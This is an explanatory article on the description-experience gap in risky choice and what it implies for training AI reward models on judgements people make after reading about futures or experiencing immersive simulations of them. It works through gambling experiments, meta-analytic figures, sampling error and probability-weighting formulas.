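# The description-experience gap and judging futures by text or by immersive simulation

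## What is the difference between reading about a future and simulating it?

People often choose differently when they read the odds of an uncertain outcome than when they learn those odds by seeing outcomes one at a time. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with small monetary gambles, but the finding is relevant to a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Under that proposal, people would judge possible futures by watching or entering computer simulations of them instead of reading written descriptions, and developers would train AI on those judgements.

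Suppose a coastal town of 40,000 people moves onto floating platforms to escape the rising sea, and two judges (people who say which of two futures is better) learn about it in different ways. The first reads a page that gives the rents, the average journey to work, and the engineers' estimate of a 5% chance that, within thirty years, a storm will break the moorings and drive everyone out for good. The second spends an hour in a virtual-reality simulation of the town, which covers the same thirty years in short scenes. He hears water under the floor, gets lost on the way to the school, and listens to a neighbour complain about the damp. No storm comes. Afterwards he has some idea of what an ordinary morning there is like, which the reader lacks, but he doesn't know there was a 5% chance that everyone would have to leave for good.

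The two may well disagree about whether to build it. The storm and the damp would each cause some of the disagreement, and no one could tell from their verdicts alone how much each caused.

### Why ask people to judge futures at all

Most alignment research uses preferences as a stand-in for human values. The literature review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found this in 82% of the papers it covered. Researchers typically collect preferences by having a language model write two responses to a prompt and asking a person, or another language model, to judge between them. But a judge who prefers the answer that recommends the floating town has not said how she would value living there, or how heavily the storm should count, because she was only comparing answers.

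The gap in the evidence matters more as AI systems become more capable. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more of them it has to represent as people would value them, and that some of these outcomes will be new technologies or catastrophes without precedent. Data about other people can help predict someone's preferences among familiar goods. For example, high earners are more likely to prefer opera to country music, so income is a clue to taste. Nobody has comparable data for something as new as floating towns.

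*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses the same difficulty as an engineering problem. An AI should know that certain outcomes are bad before it has ever brought them about, but machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs like those in their training data. One remedy the paper considers is to have a generative model create hypothetical scenarios and ask people about them. Leike and colleagues were doubtful, because the generated videos might miss important details or people might not be able to make sense of them. They suggested that it could be more practical to give feedback in ordinary language, much as people learn about bad outcomes from stories.

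Leike and colleagues had already considered the choice between text and simulation in 2018, and they leaned towards text. Part of their reason is weaker now, because generated video has become easy to follow. The other part still applies, because a generator trained on footage of existing towns may get the important details of a floating town wrong, and a clear picture makes such errors harder to notice.

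### How comparisons train an AI

Developers train an AI on judges' verdicts through a reward model, which they fit to the judges' comparisons and then use to score the AI's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors marked one clip as better, marked the two as equally good, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The reward model learned from these answers to score clips, and the AI learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did.

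The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives option A the score r_A and option B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. With r_A = 2 and r_B = 1 the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%; with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way: the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

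In training, developers start with the judges' choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 73 of 100 judges who read about the floating town prefer it to staying ashore behind a sea wall. The best-fitting difference in scores is then the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about +1 in favour of the town. If another 100 judges visit both futures by headset and only 27 prefer the town, the difference becomes about −1. An AI trained on the readers' verdicts would favour building the town, while one trained on the visitors' verdicts would favour the wall, even though both groups judged the same two futures.

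Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge responds at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This accounts for random errors in either direction, but not for an influence that pushes most judges the same way. Changing the medium in which judges are shown a future could have that effect. Collecting more comparisons in the same medium would then make the reward model more confident without correcting the bias.

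The method scores a clip by adding up the scores of its moments, with every moment counting equally, early or late. This is harmless over two seconds, but it is a strong assumption about how anyone judges a future of thirty years. Comparing futures would also take longer than comparing clips. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind one set of robotics results took less than an hour. If people spent an hour in each future, 700 comparisons would take 1,400 hours. If they read a one-page description of each future instead, at three minutes a page, the comparisons would take 70 hours.

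### Four things that change at once

Replacing a written description of a future with an immersive simulation changes at least four things. An experimenter who compares only the two complete versions cannot tell which of these changes affected people's judgments.

**Stated or sampled odds.** The reader is told that the storm has a 5% chance of happening. The visitor sees one run, a single simulated course of events drawn from all the ways the future could go. One run doesn't show him the probabilities he needs to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a judge values thirty calm years in the floating town at 100 and a future with the storm at −300. The town's expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−300) = 80. If the sea wall is certain to be worth 85, it has a slightly higher expected value.

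The visitor never meets the 80. He meets the 100 or, one time in twenty, the −300. Making the simulation more vivid is no help here, because a calm run in finer detail is still a calm run. Nor is it enough to recruit more judges and give each of them one run. Of 100 visitors about 95 would see a calm town and, going by what they saw, prefer it to the wall. About five would see the storm and prefer the wall. A reward model fitted to those votes puts the town ahead by the logarithm of 95/5, or roughly 2.9 points, when expected value puts it behind. The votes carry the number of judges on each side and leave out how much was at stake for the five. (Whether a judge ought to go by expected value at all is a separate dispute.)

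Text describes a future in words, while an immersive simulation presents it as a sensory scene. A text about damp housing might mention the damp and give a humidity figure, whereas a headset can show a stain on the ceiling and play a cough through the wall. This difference need not involve probabilities. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) counts images, as well as words and numbers, as descriptions. It places description and experience at opposite ends of a continuum, on which a story keeps more of the original experience than a statistic does.

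Unlike a reader, the user of an interactive simulation can affect what happens, so his choices help determine which sample of the future he sees. The visitor who turned left never saw the harbour, and he would have escaped a later storm if he had moved back ashore after ten years. Hertwig and Wulff make a related point about real risks. How well a person's experience represents a risk, they argue, depends partly on whether he is only observing or is pursuing goals that change how likely the harm is. Interactivity is also distinct from immersion. A film that surrounds the viewer is immersive but gives him nothing to do, while a city-building game on a laptop is interactive without surrounding anyone.

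The written description gives the average journey to work for all 40,000 residents, but a visitor to the simulation has been only one of them, who lives in a particular flat and can walk easily. A wheelchair user on the outermost platform would have had a different hour in the same town and the same weather. More runs from the same flat would not fix this, because they vary the weather but keep the same resident.

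The four can occur in almost any combination, as some possible formats show.

| Format | Odds | What the judge perceives | What the judge does | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | stated | words and numbers | reads | outside |
| First-person short story | usually absent | words | reads | inside |
| Film of one run, shot from the air | a single draw | pictures and sound | watches | outside |
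| Headset simulation, one run | a single draw | surrounding scene | acts | inside |
| The same, with the 5% on a sign at the entrance | stated, plus a single draw | surrounding scene | acts | inside |
| Gamble with two unlabelled buttons | sampled many times | numbers on a screen | clicks | none |

Psychologists use the format in the last row to study the description-experience gap. A participant sees two buttons, and each click draws one payoff from a hidden set of outcomes. In the most common version, the participant clicks freely, without winning or losing anything, and then chooses one button for a final draw. The experimenter compares these choices with those of people who read the same outcomes and odds. The task doesn't show participants a town or a neighbour, or ask them to take up anyone's point of view. The gap is real and fairly large, averaging 13 percentage points in Hertwig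 and Wulff's account when the rare outcome has a probability of 5% or less, but it reflects only the difference between stated and sampled odds, not the other differences in the table.

This limits what the gap can establish about simulated futures. It gives a reason to expect that judges who only sample will treat the storm differently from judges who read about it, but not that a headset will make people kinder or more attached to a place. An experiment that found such an effect would not be evidence about rare outcomes unless it also varied how people learned the odds. The button task also differs from the headset visit in how much people sample, since its participants usually draw several times and the visitor drew once. Hertwig and Wulff describe experience as typically "a momentary sample", and a single run is an extreme case of that.

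No study has yet tested the whole proposal by having people judge the same unfamiliar futures as text and in immersive simulation, then training an AI on each set of judgments. Researchers have tested parts of it, including hindsight simulation, in which a judge sees the simulated consequences of an AI's answer before rating it.

### What world generators can produce

Designers can build a simulated town by hand, but doing so for every future an AI might propose would be slow, so most of the proposal's interest depends on software that generates worlds on request. Google opened one such system, Genie 4, to paying subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It turns a written prompt into a realistic scene with sound, which the user can move through and alter while it runs. Its limitations, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, include a maximum of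 "a few minutes of continuous interaction", visual details that drift as a session goes on, and difficulty modelling several independent agents at once. A rival system has no preset session length, according to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), but long sessions can still be inconsistent. Hwang, Shin and Park (2026) found in *PokéWorld* that standard training fails when events in a role-playing game depend on choices the player made minutes or hours earlier.

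Genie 4 therefore can't generate a full hour in the floating town in one session, and it is weak at simulating a town full of people interacting. Length and consistency will probably improve. Getting the odds right is a separate problem, because a generator can produce an entirely convincing storm without producing storms in 5% of its runs.

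## How do people weigh rare outcomes they read about and rare outcomes they sample?

Even if a world generator got the odds right, and storms broke the moorings in exactly 5% of its runs, judges might give the storm too much or too little weight. The direction of the error could depend on whether they had read about the storm or sampled it. The evidence comes mainly from the two-button gambles, which psychologists run in three versions.

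### Three versions of the button task

Hertwig and Erev (2009) call the apparatus a "computerized money machine" in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*. In the free-sampling version, participants can try the buttons in any order and stop whenever they like, then make one final draw that counts for money.

The version with partial feedback has no separate sampling stage. Every click wins or loses money, often over a hundred rounds, and the participant sees only the payoff from the button she pressed. To learn more about the button she doubts, she has to give up a click on the one that seems to pay better. With full feedback she doesn't face this tradeoff, because after every click the screen also shows what the other button would have paid.

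Free sampling is the closest of these to the alignment proposal, since a judge would look at runs of two futures, with nothing at stake while looking, and then give one verdict. Someone who moved to the floating town would get partial feedback, because he would learn how his own years there went but never how he would have fared behind the sea wall.

Hertwig and Erev report a description-experience gap in all three versions. After a hundred rounds with full feedback, rare outcomes still had less influence than their probability warranted.

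### The 2004 experiment

An early experiment with partial feedback offered people an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3, and they took the gamble 63% of the time. In a different study that described the same kind of choice in words and numbers, only 20% of people took the gamble. But people in the first experiment had both learned the odds from experience and chosen repeatedly. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) used free sampling to separate these two factors, since it lets people learn from experience but make only one choice that counts.

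They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen, and the other half learned about them by sampling. Each student saw three of the six problems, so each percentage below is based on 25 people. Each point was worth 2 cents, so the top prize was 64 cents. In four of the problems, students chose between a gamble and a sure amount.

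| Gamble (otherwise 0) | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

Whether readers or samplers took a gamble more often depended on whether its rare outcome was good or bad. More readers than samplers took the gamble with a rare win of 32, and fewer took the one with a rare loss of 32. In the last two rows, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of getting 0. More readers than samplers turned down the gamble when 0 meant missing a win of 4, and more took it when 0 meant avoiding a loss of 4.

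The other two problems had no sure option. When the choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3, 64% of readers and 12% of samplers chose the 2.5% chance of 32. When it was between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, 64% of readers and 44% of samplers chose the 20% chance of 4. This was the only one of the six differences that was not statistically significant. The average difference was 36 percentage points. The samplers' choices had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the earlier experiment with partial feedback, so Hertwig and colleagues concluded that the differences came from how people had learned the odds, not from repeated choices.

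The 36-point average is considerably larger than later research found. The groups were small, and the researchers had picked problems on which a difference in weighting would lead to different choices.

### What "as-if" weighting means

Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, since nobody in the experiment reported them. If a person values every point equally, a chance of winning 32 is worth as much to her as a sure 3 when she gives it a weight of 3/32, or about 9.4%. If she takes the sure 3, she has chosen as if the chance of winning 32 had a weight below 9.4%, although its true probability was 10%. Of the samplers, 80% chose this way, compared with 52% of the readers. In the gamble on winning 4, the chance of getting nothing had a true probability of 20%, and its break-even weight is 25%. Most readers (64%) chose as if its weight were above 25%, compared with only 12% of samplers.

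Underweighting here is measured against an outcome's true probability, not how often the person saw it. A sampler who never drew the 32 is therefore counted as underweighting it, even though she didn't know it existed. Such sampling error accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it.

The table also only partly supports the usual summary that readers overweight rare outcomes and samplers underweight them. In the two 10% rows, samplers do seem to underweight the rare outcome. In the two 80% rows, most samplers took the gamble on winning 4 (expected value 3.2 against 3) and accepted the sure loss of 3, but someone who weighted the 20% chance accurately would have made the same choices. Across all four rows, the safer conclusion is that rare outcomes counted for less with samplers than with readers.

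For choices from stated odds, the standard account is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It assumes that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a gamble with one outcome other than zero, the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ (gamma) is a number that researchers estimate from people's choices. With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. With values somewhat below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less; values above 1 have the opposite effect.

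Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a gain then counts as about 19%, and an 80% chance as about 61%. If we ignore the theory's separate curve for how people value amounts of money, a 10% chance of winning 32 is worth about 6.0 to readers and an 80% chance of winning 4 is worth about 2.4, although both have an expected value of 3.2. Readers should therefore prefer the first gamble to a sure 3 and refuse the second. By the same reasoning, they should avoid the 10% gamble and accept the 80% one when the outcomes are losses. The readers' choices in 2004 fit these predictions in three of the four rows and split almost evenly in the other. The samplers' choices in the 10% rows require a curve bent the other way. For example, an arbitrary γ of 1.4 makes a 10% chance count as about 4%.

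The formula also suggests that people who read about a rare loss give it too much weight. With γ at 0.69, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%. A judge who values the storm at −300 would then take 33 points off the value of the floating town, when expected value takes off only 15. It is unknown whether weights estimated from small sums of money carry over to losing one's home. If they do, a judge who has read the correct odds will still weigh the storm too heavily.

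### How large the gap is, and when

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the most thorough measurement of the gap in free-sampling experiments. Its 80 data sets include the raw data from nearly all qualifying studies. In them, 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from sampled experience, and 2,208 made 31,353 choices from descriptions.

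Wulff and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. The first looks at outcomes with a probability of 20% or less. When the rare outcome is good, the gap is how much more often readers choose the option containing it than samplers do; when it is bad, the gap is how much more often readers avoid that option. This gap averaged 9.7 percentage points and went in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets. The second measure is how often choices match the predictions of cumulative prospect theory, which assumes that people overweight rare outcomes. On average, choices from experience matched the predictions 13.4 percentage points less often than choices from description, and they matched less often in 29 of 35 data sets. There were slight signs of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the results.

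These averages conceal a large difference between kinds of choice.

| Choice and measure | Rare outcome up to 15% | Rare outcome above 15% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe option, rare-outcome measure | 23.5 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| One safe option, prospect-theory measure | 23.5 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Two risky options, rare-outcome measure | 6.7 | −2.7 | 2.1 |
| Two risky options, prospect-theory measure | 12.4 | 2 | 7.5 |

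(All figures are gaps in percentage points; the negative one means the gap ran slightly the other way.) Hertwig and Wulff, summarising the meta-analysis a few years later, put the gap at 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 without, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the method, but the gap is larger with a safe option either way. The gap also grows as the rare outcome gets rarer. Wulff and colleagues limit that finding to choices with a safe option, although the averages for two risky options move in the same direction.

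One likely reason for the contrast is that two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, and sampling may affect the weights of both in the same way. Some problems can't reveal a gap because underweighting and overweighting the rare outcome lead to the same choice. Wulff and colleagues counted 40% of the choices between two risky options as problems of this kind, but only 13% of those with a safe option. Only 28% of all the choices they analysed included a safe option, which lowers the overall averages.

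The earlier example was the kind of choice that produces a large gap, because the sea wall was certain to be worth 85. Real sea walls sometimes fail. If the wall and the floating town each carry a small chance of disaster, the gambling experiments give much less reason to expect readers and samplers to disagree about which is better. An experiment that compared one strange future with a guaranteed status quo would therefore probably overstate how much the medium matters when people choose between two strange futures.

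Other features of the experiments had smaller or less consistent effects. Problems involving losses produced larger gaps than problems involving only gains, but only on the prospect-theory measure. The gap shrank somewhat as participants worked through more problems. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference, which is mildly reassuring about using judges with no personal stake in the outcome. Hertwig and Wulff report that partial feedback gave similar results to free sampling, with gaps of 22.7 points when one option was safe and 7.9 when both were risky.

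### Beyond gambling

Researchers have also found differences between description and experience in consumer choice, financial risk-taking, medical decisions, strategic games and choices between sooner and later rewards. Hertwig and Wulff, who list these and several more, caution that not all of these differences involve overweighting rare outcomes in one condition and underweighting them in the other.

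Experience can improve causal reasoning for reasons unrelated to how people weigh rare outcomes. If the pavement is wet and you learn that a sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation. People often adjust too little for this. In an experiment that Wulff and colleagues describe, people made larger errors after reading a verbal account of the causes than after seeing a series of cases.

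### Recent extensions

Most of the gambling studies show people numbers, whereas a simulation shows them scenes. *Comparing the Description-Experience Gap Across Numerical and Pictographic Risk Representations* reports two preregistered experiments that address a small part of this difference. Each participant made choices in four formats: a numerical summary, an icon array summary, numbers sampled one at a time, and icons sampled one at a time. The gap was smaller with icons, mainly because people chose differently when the summary used icons instead of numbers. This remained true in the second experiment, which tested the effects of keeping past samples visible and of automating the sampling. Showing a judge a picture of the whole distribution is therefore quite different from showing them a single outcome, as a run of the floating town does.

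Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, studied choices between a described option and a sampled one, which earlier research had mostly ignored. In two experiments, people chose between two described options, two sampled options, or one of each. Tiede and colleagues then estimated how people weighted the probabilities and valued the amounts, using the outcomes that participants had seen. These estimates differed clearly between the all-described and all-sampled conditions. In the mixed condition, the estimates showed no such difference between the described option and the sampled one, and people did not favour either. The researchers suggest that people put both options into a common form to compare them. A judge who reads about the sea wall and visits the floating town may do the same, although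 this would not help him if he never saw a storm during the visit.

How people weigh rare outcomes may also depend heavily on how fully the task lets them learn the range of outcomes. *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) compared two tasks in which people learned entirely from experience. In the task that made the whole distribution easier to learn, participants preferred treasure chests with rare large gains to chests with rare poor outcomes, as people usually do when they read the odds. In the other task, which involved repeated choices, this preference disappeared when participants predicted how happy they would be, and it reversed in their actual choices. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered parts of the study. If the result holds up, some of the "experience" effect comes from particular ways of sampling, and a designer of simulations could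 change it.

Language models replace human judges in some alignment training, and they show a version of the gap too. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented gambles to 20 models and 360 people, either with stated odds or with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reading a list is only partly like sampling, since the reader sees every outcome at once and doesn't choose what to sample. Even so, conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose very differently in the two formats. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, changed much less and mostly favored the option with the higher expected payoff.

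Lists moved both kinds of model away from maximising expected payoff, but moved the human participants towards it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who used a conversational model of that generation as a judge could have changed its verdicts just by replacing the stated odds with a record of simulated runs, and a human judge's verdicts might have moved in a different direction.

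## Why do reading and sampling lead to different choices?

Someone who samples may neglect a rare outcome because she never drew it, because she drew it early and later draws outweighed it, or because odds she has observed affect her differently from odds she has read. The difference matters because showing a judge more simulated runs would help if she had never seen a storm, but it wouldn't necessarily change how much weight she gives a storm once she has seen one.

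### Small samples usually miss rare outcomes

Suppose a button pays 32 with a probability of 10% and otherwise pays nothing. If thousands of people each draw five times, the 32 comes up in about 10% of all the draws. But no one sees it at a rate of 10% in their own sample, because 59% of the people never see it and the other 41% see it at least once in five draws, a rate of 20% or more.

| Draws per person | See the 32 too rarely | See it exactly 10% of the time | See it too often |
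|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | impossible | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 20 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| 100 | 45% | 13% | 42% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of sightings in N independent draws. For rare outcomes the distribution is lopsided: many people see slightly too few, and a smaller number see far too many. Statisticians measure the lopsidedness as

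skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p))

where p is the outcome's true probability. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero, as happens here when p is 50%. With p at 10%, the skewness is about 1.2 for five draws, 0.6 for twenty and 0.3 for a hundred. With p at 2.5% and five draws, it is 2.7. Rare outcomes and small samples therefore make a bad combination.

People take small samples. Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws per problem across both buttons, and only 14 when one button was safe. In 36% of choices, at least one possible outcome, typically the rare one, had never appeared in the person's sample. The frequencies people saw matched the true odds in just 1% of cases.

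The problem can be worse than that. In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice: The Role of Sample Size and Experienced Probabilities*, Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) gave the six problems from the 2004 experiment to 44 psychology students in Basel, who made a median of 11 draws. The rare outcome never appeared in 50.3% of the trials and appeared too seldom in another 10.5%. Low stakes probably explain some of this, since each point was worth about four US cents. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten, people made about three times as many draws.

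An example from Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, shows how missing outcomes affect a choice. One button has a 2.5% chance of paying 32, and the other has a 25% chance of paying 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 will see only zeros from the first button, and about 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second. Those 73 will sensibly choose the second button, because the first appears never to pay, and the experimenter will count this as underweighting the rare payoff.

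### Small samples make choosing easier

A small sample also tends to exaggerate the difference between two options. An 80% chance of winning 4 has an expected value of 3.2, so it beats a sure 3 by only 6% of the larger value. After five draws from the gamble, about a third of people have seen no zeros, so their average is 4 and the difference is 25%. Another fifth have seen two zeros, so their average is 2.4 and the sure 3 looks better by 20%. Only the 41% who have seen exactly one zero have an average of 3.2, which gives them the same small difference as someone who reads the odds.

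Sampling can make the difference between options look larger than it is, which is called the amplification effect. In the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues, the median difference between options was about 40% in the outcomes samplers saw and 19% in the descriptions readers compared. Samplers' choices were also more consistent with their evidence. Readers picked the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. Samplers who had seen every possible outcome picked the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time, and those who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time.

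So people's choices most closely matched their evidence when that evidence was incomplete. Judges who have watched only a few runs of a simulated future may therefore find the decision easy and each give consistent answers. A developer could mistake that ease and consistency for good data.

The same figures suggest that samplers may not be weighting probabilities at all. A person can add up what each button has paid, divide by the number of draws and choose the higher average, without estimating how likely the 32 is. Psychologists call this the natural-mean heuristic. It gives every draw equal weight, so when someone who uses it seems to neglect a rare outcome, it is because that outcome was underrepresented in her sample.

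### Recency

Early experiments suggested that people give more weight to the last draws before a choice than to the first ones, an effect known as recency. Recency would make sampling error worse, because someone who draws 14 times but relies mainly on the last seven has in effect taken a smaller sample.

The published evidence on whether the order of draws matters is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later draws counted for more (recency), two found that early draws did, and nine found no effect of order. When they reanalyzed the raw data, later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones, by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points, if people could stop sampling whenever they liked. The difference disappeared if the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

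Forgetting doesn't explain this well, since the fixed samples tended to be longer and should have strained memory more. A better explanation may be that people stop sampling once a draw settles their choice. A woman leaning towards the gamble might keep drawing until she feels sure, then stop when a 32 comes up. Her last draw agrees with her choice even if she remembers all the others perfectly. Another possibility is that people who control the sampling revise a running impression after each draw, which gives recent draws more weight. Wulff and colleagues find neither explanation fully satisfactory, and they point out that stopping in this way can't by itself make people underweight rare outcomes. Recency seems to be a minor cause of the gap at most.

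### Does a gap remain when the information is equal?

The main dispute is whether sampling error explains nearly all of the gap. If it does, the gap arises mostly because samples misrepresent the gambles, and readers and samplers would agree if they had the same information. Otherwise, people must also handle described and sampled information differently.

Fox and Hadar argued that sampling error explains nearly all of the gap. They tested prospect theory on the samplers' choices from the 2004 experiment. The theory predicted only 27% of the choices when they used the true odds, but 69% when they used the frequencies each person had seen, slightly better than the 63% it predicted for readers. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates were close to what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97,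 so misjudging the sample also contributed little to the gap.

This is strong evidence that sampling error matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that it is the only factor. Someone who has seen only zeros from one button and some 3s from the other will choose the 3s under almost any theory of choice, so some of the 69% were easy predictions. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued for an effect beyond sampling error.

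The more direct approach is to give readers and samplers equivalent information and see whether they still choose differently. Wulff and colleagues collected results from several versions of this approach.

| How researchers reduced or removed sampling error | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Paid more, so that people sampled more | 13 |
| Required a large number of draws | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 |
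| Required many draws, without replacement, so that samples matched the true odds | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| Used an algorithm to keep samples close to the true odds | 4.1 and 26.1 |
| Gave readers a description of what a sampler had seen | 4.8 and 10 |
| Counted only trials in which the sample happened to match the true odds | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points. In most of the experiments one option was safe, and the gap is usually about 20 points in that case, so taken at face value, most of the gap remains.

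We should treat it with some caution, because the estimates range from 3.5 to 26.1 points and some of these methods reduced sampling error without eliminating it. Describing a sampler's experience to a reader can also produce trivial problems, such as a choice between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Both people take the 3, which pushes the measured gap towards zero. Requiring a hundred draws can have the opposite effect, because people may not keep track of everything they were shown.

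Camilleri and Newell (2009), in *The role of representation in experience-based choice*, tried to address this last problem. They had 80 students make choices based on descriptions and on samples that an algorithm kept close to the true odds, and asked what the students believed the odds were. The students sometimes gave a percentage and sometimes adjusted how densely symbols filled a grid of 1,600 squares. On the grid, they tended to overestimate how likely rare outcomes were, more so after reading the odds than after sampling.

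The gap remained after Camilleri and Newell accounted for both the samples and the students' beliefs. The odds of choosing the option that prospect theory favours were still about 1.8 times as high for readers as for people who sampled. The students' estimates did not help to predict their choices. Camilleri and Newell suggest that people who sample may choose without using probabilities, even though they can report them when asked.

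Wulff and colleagues used another approach that didn't interfere with how people sampled. They searched their data for trials in which an outcome's frequency in a person's sample was within a tenth of its true probability, so 9% to 11% counted as a match for a 10% outcome. They found 3,681 such trials. Readers and samplers still differed overall, and in the usual direction in five of the six problems that had enough trials to examine separately.

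Missing information is the largest known cause of the gap, and for people who make only a few draws it may be the only one that matters in practice. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much is left over.

### How the gap can reverse

Researchers who think some of the gap remains after accounting for sampling error still disagree about its direction. This is partly because a person who samples outcomes can underweight one relative to its true probability while overweighting it relative to how often she saw it.

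Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016), in *How (in)variant are subjective representations of described and experienced risk and rewards?*, had 104 people work through 114 problems twice, once from descriptions and once by sampling, at least a week apart. Judged by the true odds, their choices suggested the usual gap, with rare outcomes getting less weight after sampling than after reading. Given a 2.5% chance of 32 or a 25% chance of 3, 42% chose the 32 after reading and 22% after sampling. The researchers then fitted prospect theory to the choices, using the odds each person had actually seen. In this analysis, people overweighted rare outcomes in both conditions, but after sampling they were less sensitive to differences in probability and more sensitive to differences in the amounts.

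The model uses a weighting curve with two adjustable numbers:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ sets how strongly the weight responds to probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. For gains, the estimates were γ = 0.66 and δ = 0.81 after reading, and γ = 0.53 and δ = 0.71 after sampling. A stated 10% counts as about 16%, while an outcome that turned up in 10% of a person's draws counts as about 18%. At 80%, the weights are about 67% after reading and 60% after sampling. Moving from 10% to 80% adds 51 percentage points of weight for a reader and 42 for a sampler.

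To see how this fits with the ordinary gap, take 100 people who each draw seven times from the button with a 10% chance of 32, and then choose between it and a sure 3. About 48 never see the 32, so they take the sure 3. The other 52 have seen it in at least one draw out of seven, or 14%, and on these estimates they give it a weight of at least 22%. If every point is worth the same to them, any weight above 9.4% is enough to make them gamble. Readers, with a weight of 16%, would all gamble too. The experimenter sees 100 readers and 52 samplers take the gamble and concludes that samplers underweight rare outcomes. Yet every sampler who saw the 32 gave it too much weight. (Real choices are much noisier than this.)

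*The reversed description-experience gap*, by Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, reports that in two reanalyses and three new experiments, the usual gap consistently reverses after controlling for biased samples. Wulff and colleagues list estimates from this work for five data sets. Four show more overweighting after sampling, with γ falling from 0.73 to 0.56 in one and from 0.96 to 0.55 in another. In the fifth, γ rises from 0.59 to 0.91, which means less overweighting. Other researchers analysed the same sampled choices with a different model and found underweighting.

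One reason to expect a reversal is that a sample leaves people unsure of the odds. Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010) connect the gap with an old distinction between probabilities known in advance, as with a fair die, and those that people must estimate by counting cases. Someone who has seen a 32 once in ten draws has reason to think the true chance could be well above or below 10%. If she hedges by treating the chance as somewhat closer to 50%, she will give more weight to small chances and less to large ones.

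The wider evidence doesn't settle whether people overweight or underweight rare outcomes after sampling. Wulff and colleagues counted 14 analyses that found overweighting, 12 that found underweighting, and a few that found something in between or were inconclusive. Their exploratory analysis suggests that the kind of choice matters. When a safe option was available, samplers weighted outcomes roughly in proportion to how often they had seen them, but when both options were risky, they overweighted rare outcomes much as readers do. They advise caution about this result, but if it holds, it would help explain why results have differed so much between sets of problems.

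### The same observations in a different order

*The Experience-Experience Gap* gives a reason to distinguish between kinds of sampled experience, which the discussion so far has treated as one thing. Participants learned about treasure chests by seeing how many coins were in sacks taken from them. In one task, they saw 30 sacks from one chest before moving on to the next. In the other, sacks from four chests were mixed together, and in each round participants chose between two chests and saw the contents of a sack from each. Both tasks showed 30 sacks per chest with the same contents, so differences in sampling error can't explain the results.

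People learned much less when the chests were mixed. They could still tell which chests paid more on average, but their estimates of how spread out or lopsided the payoffs were had at most 30% of an ideal observer's sensitivity.

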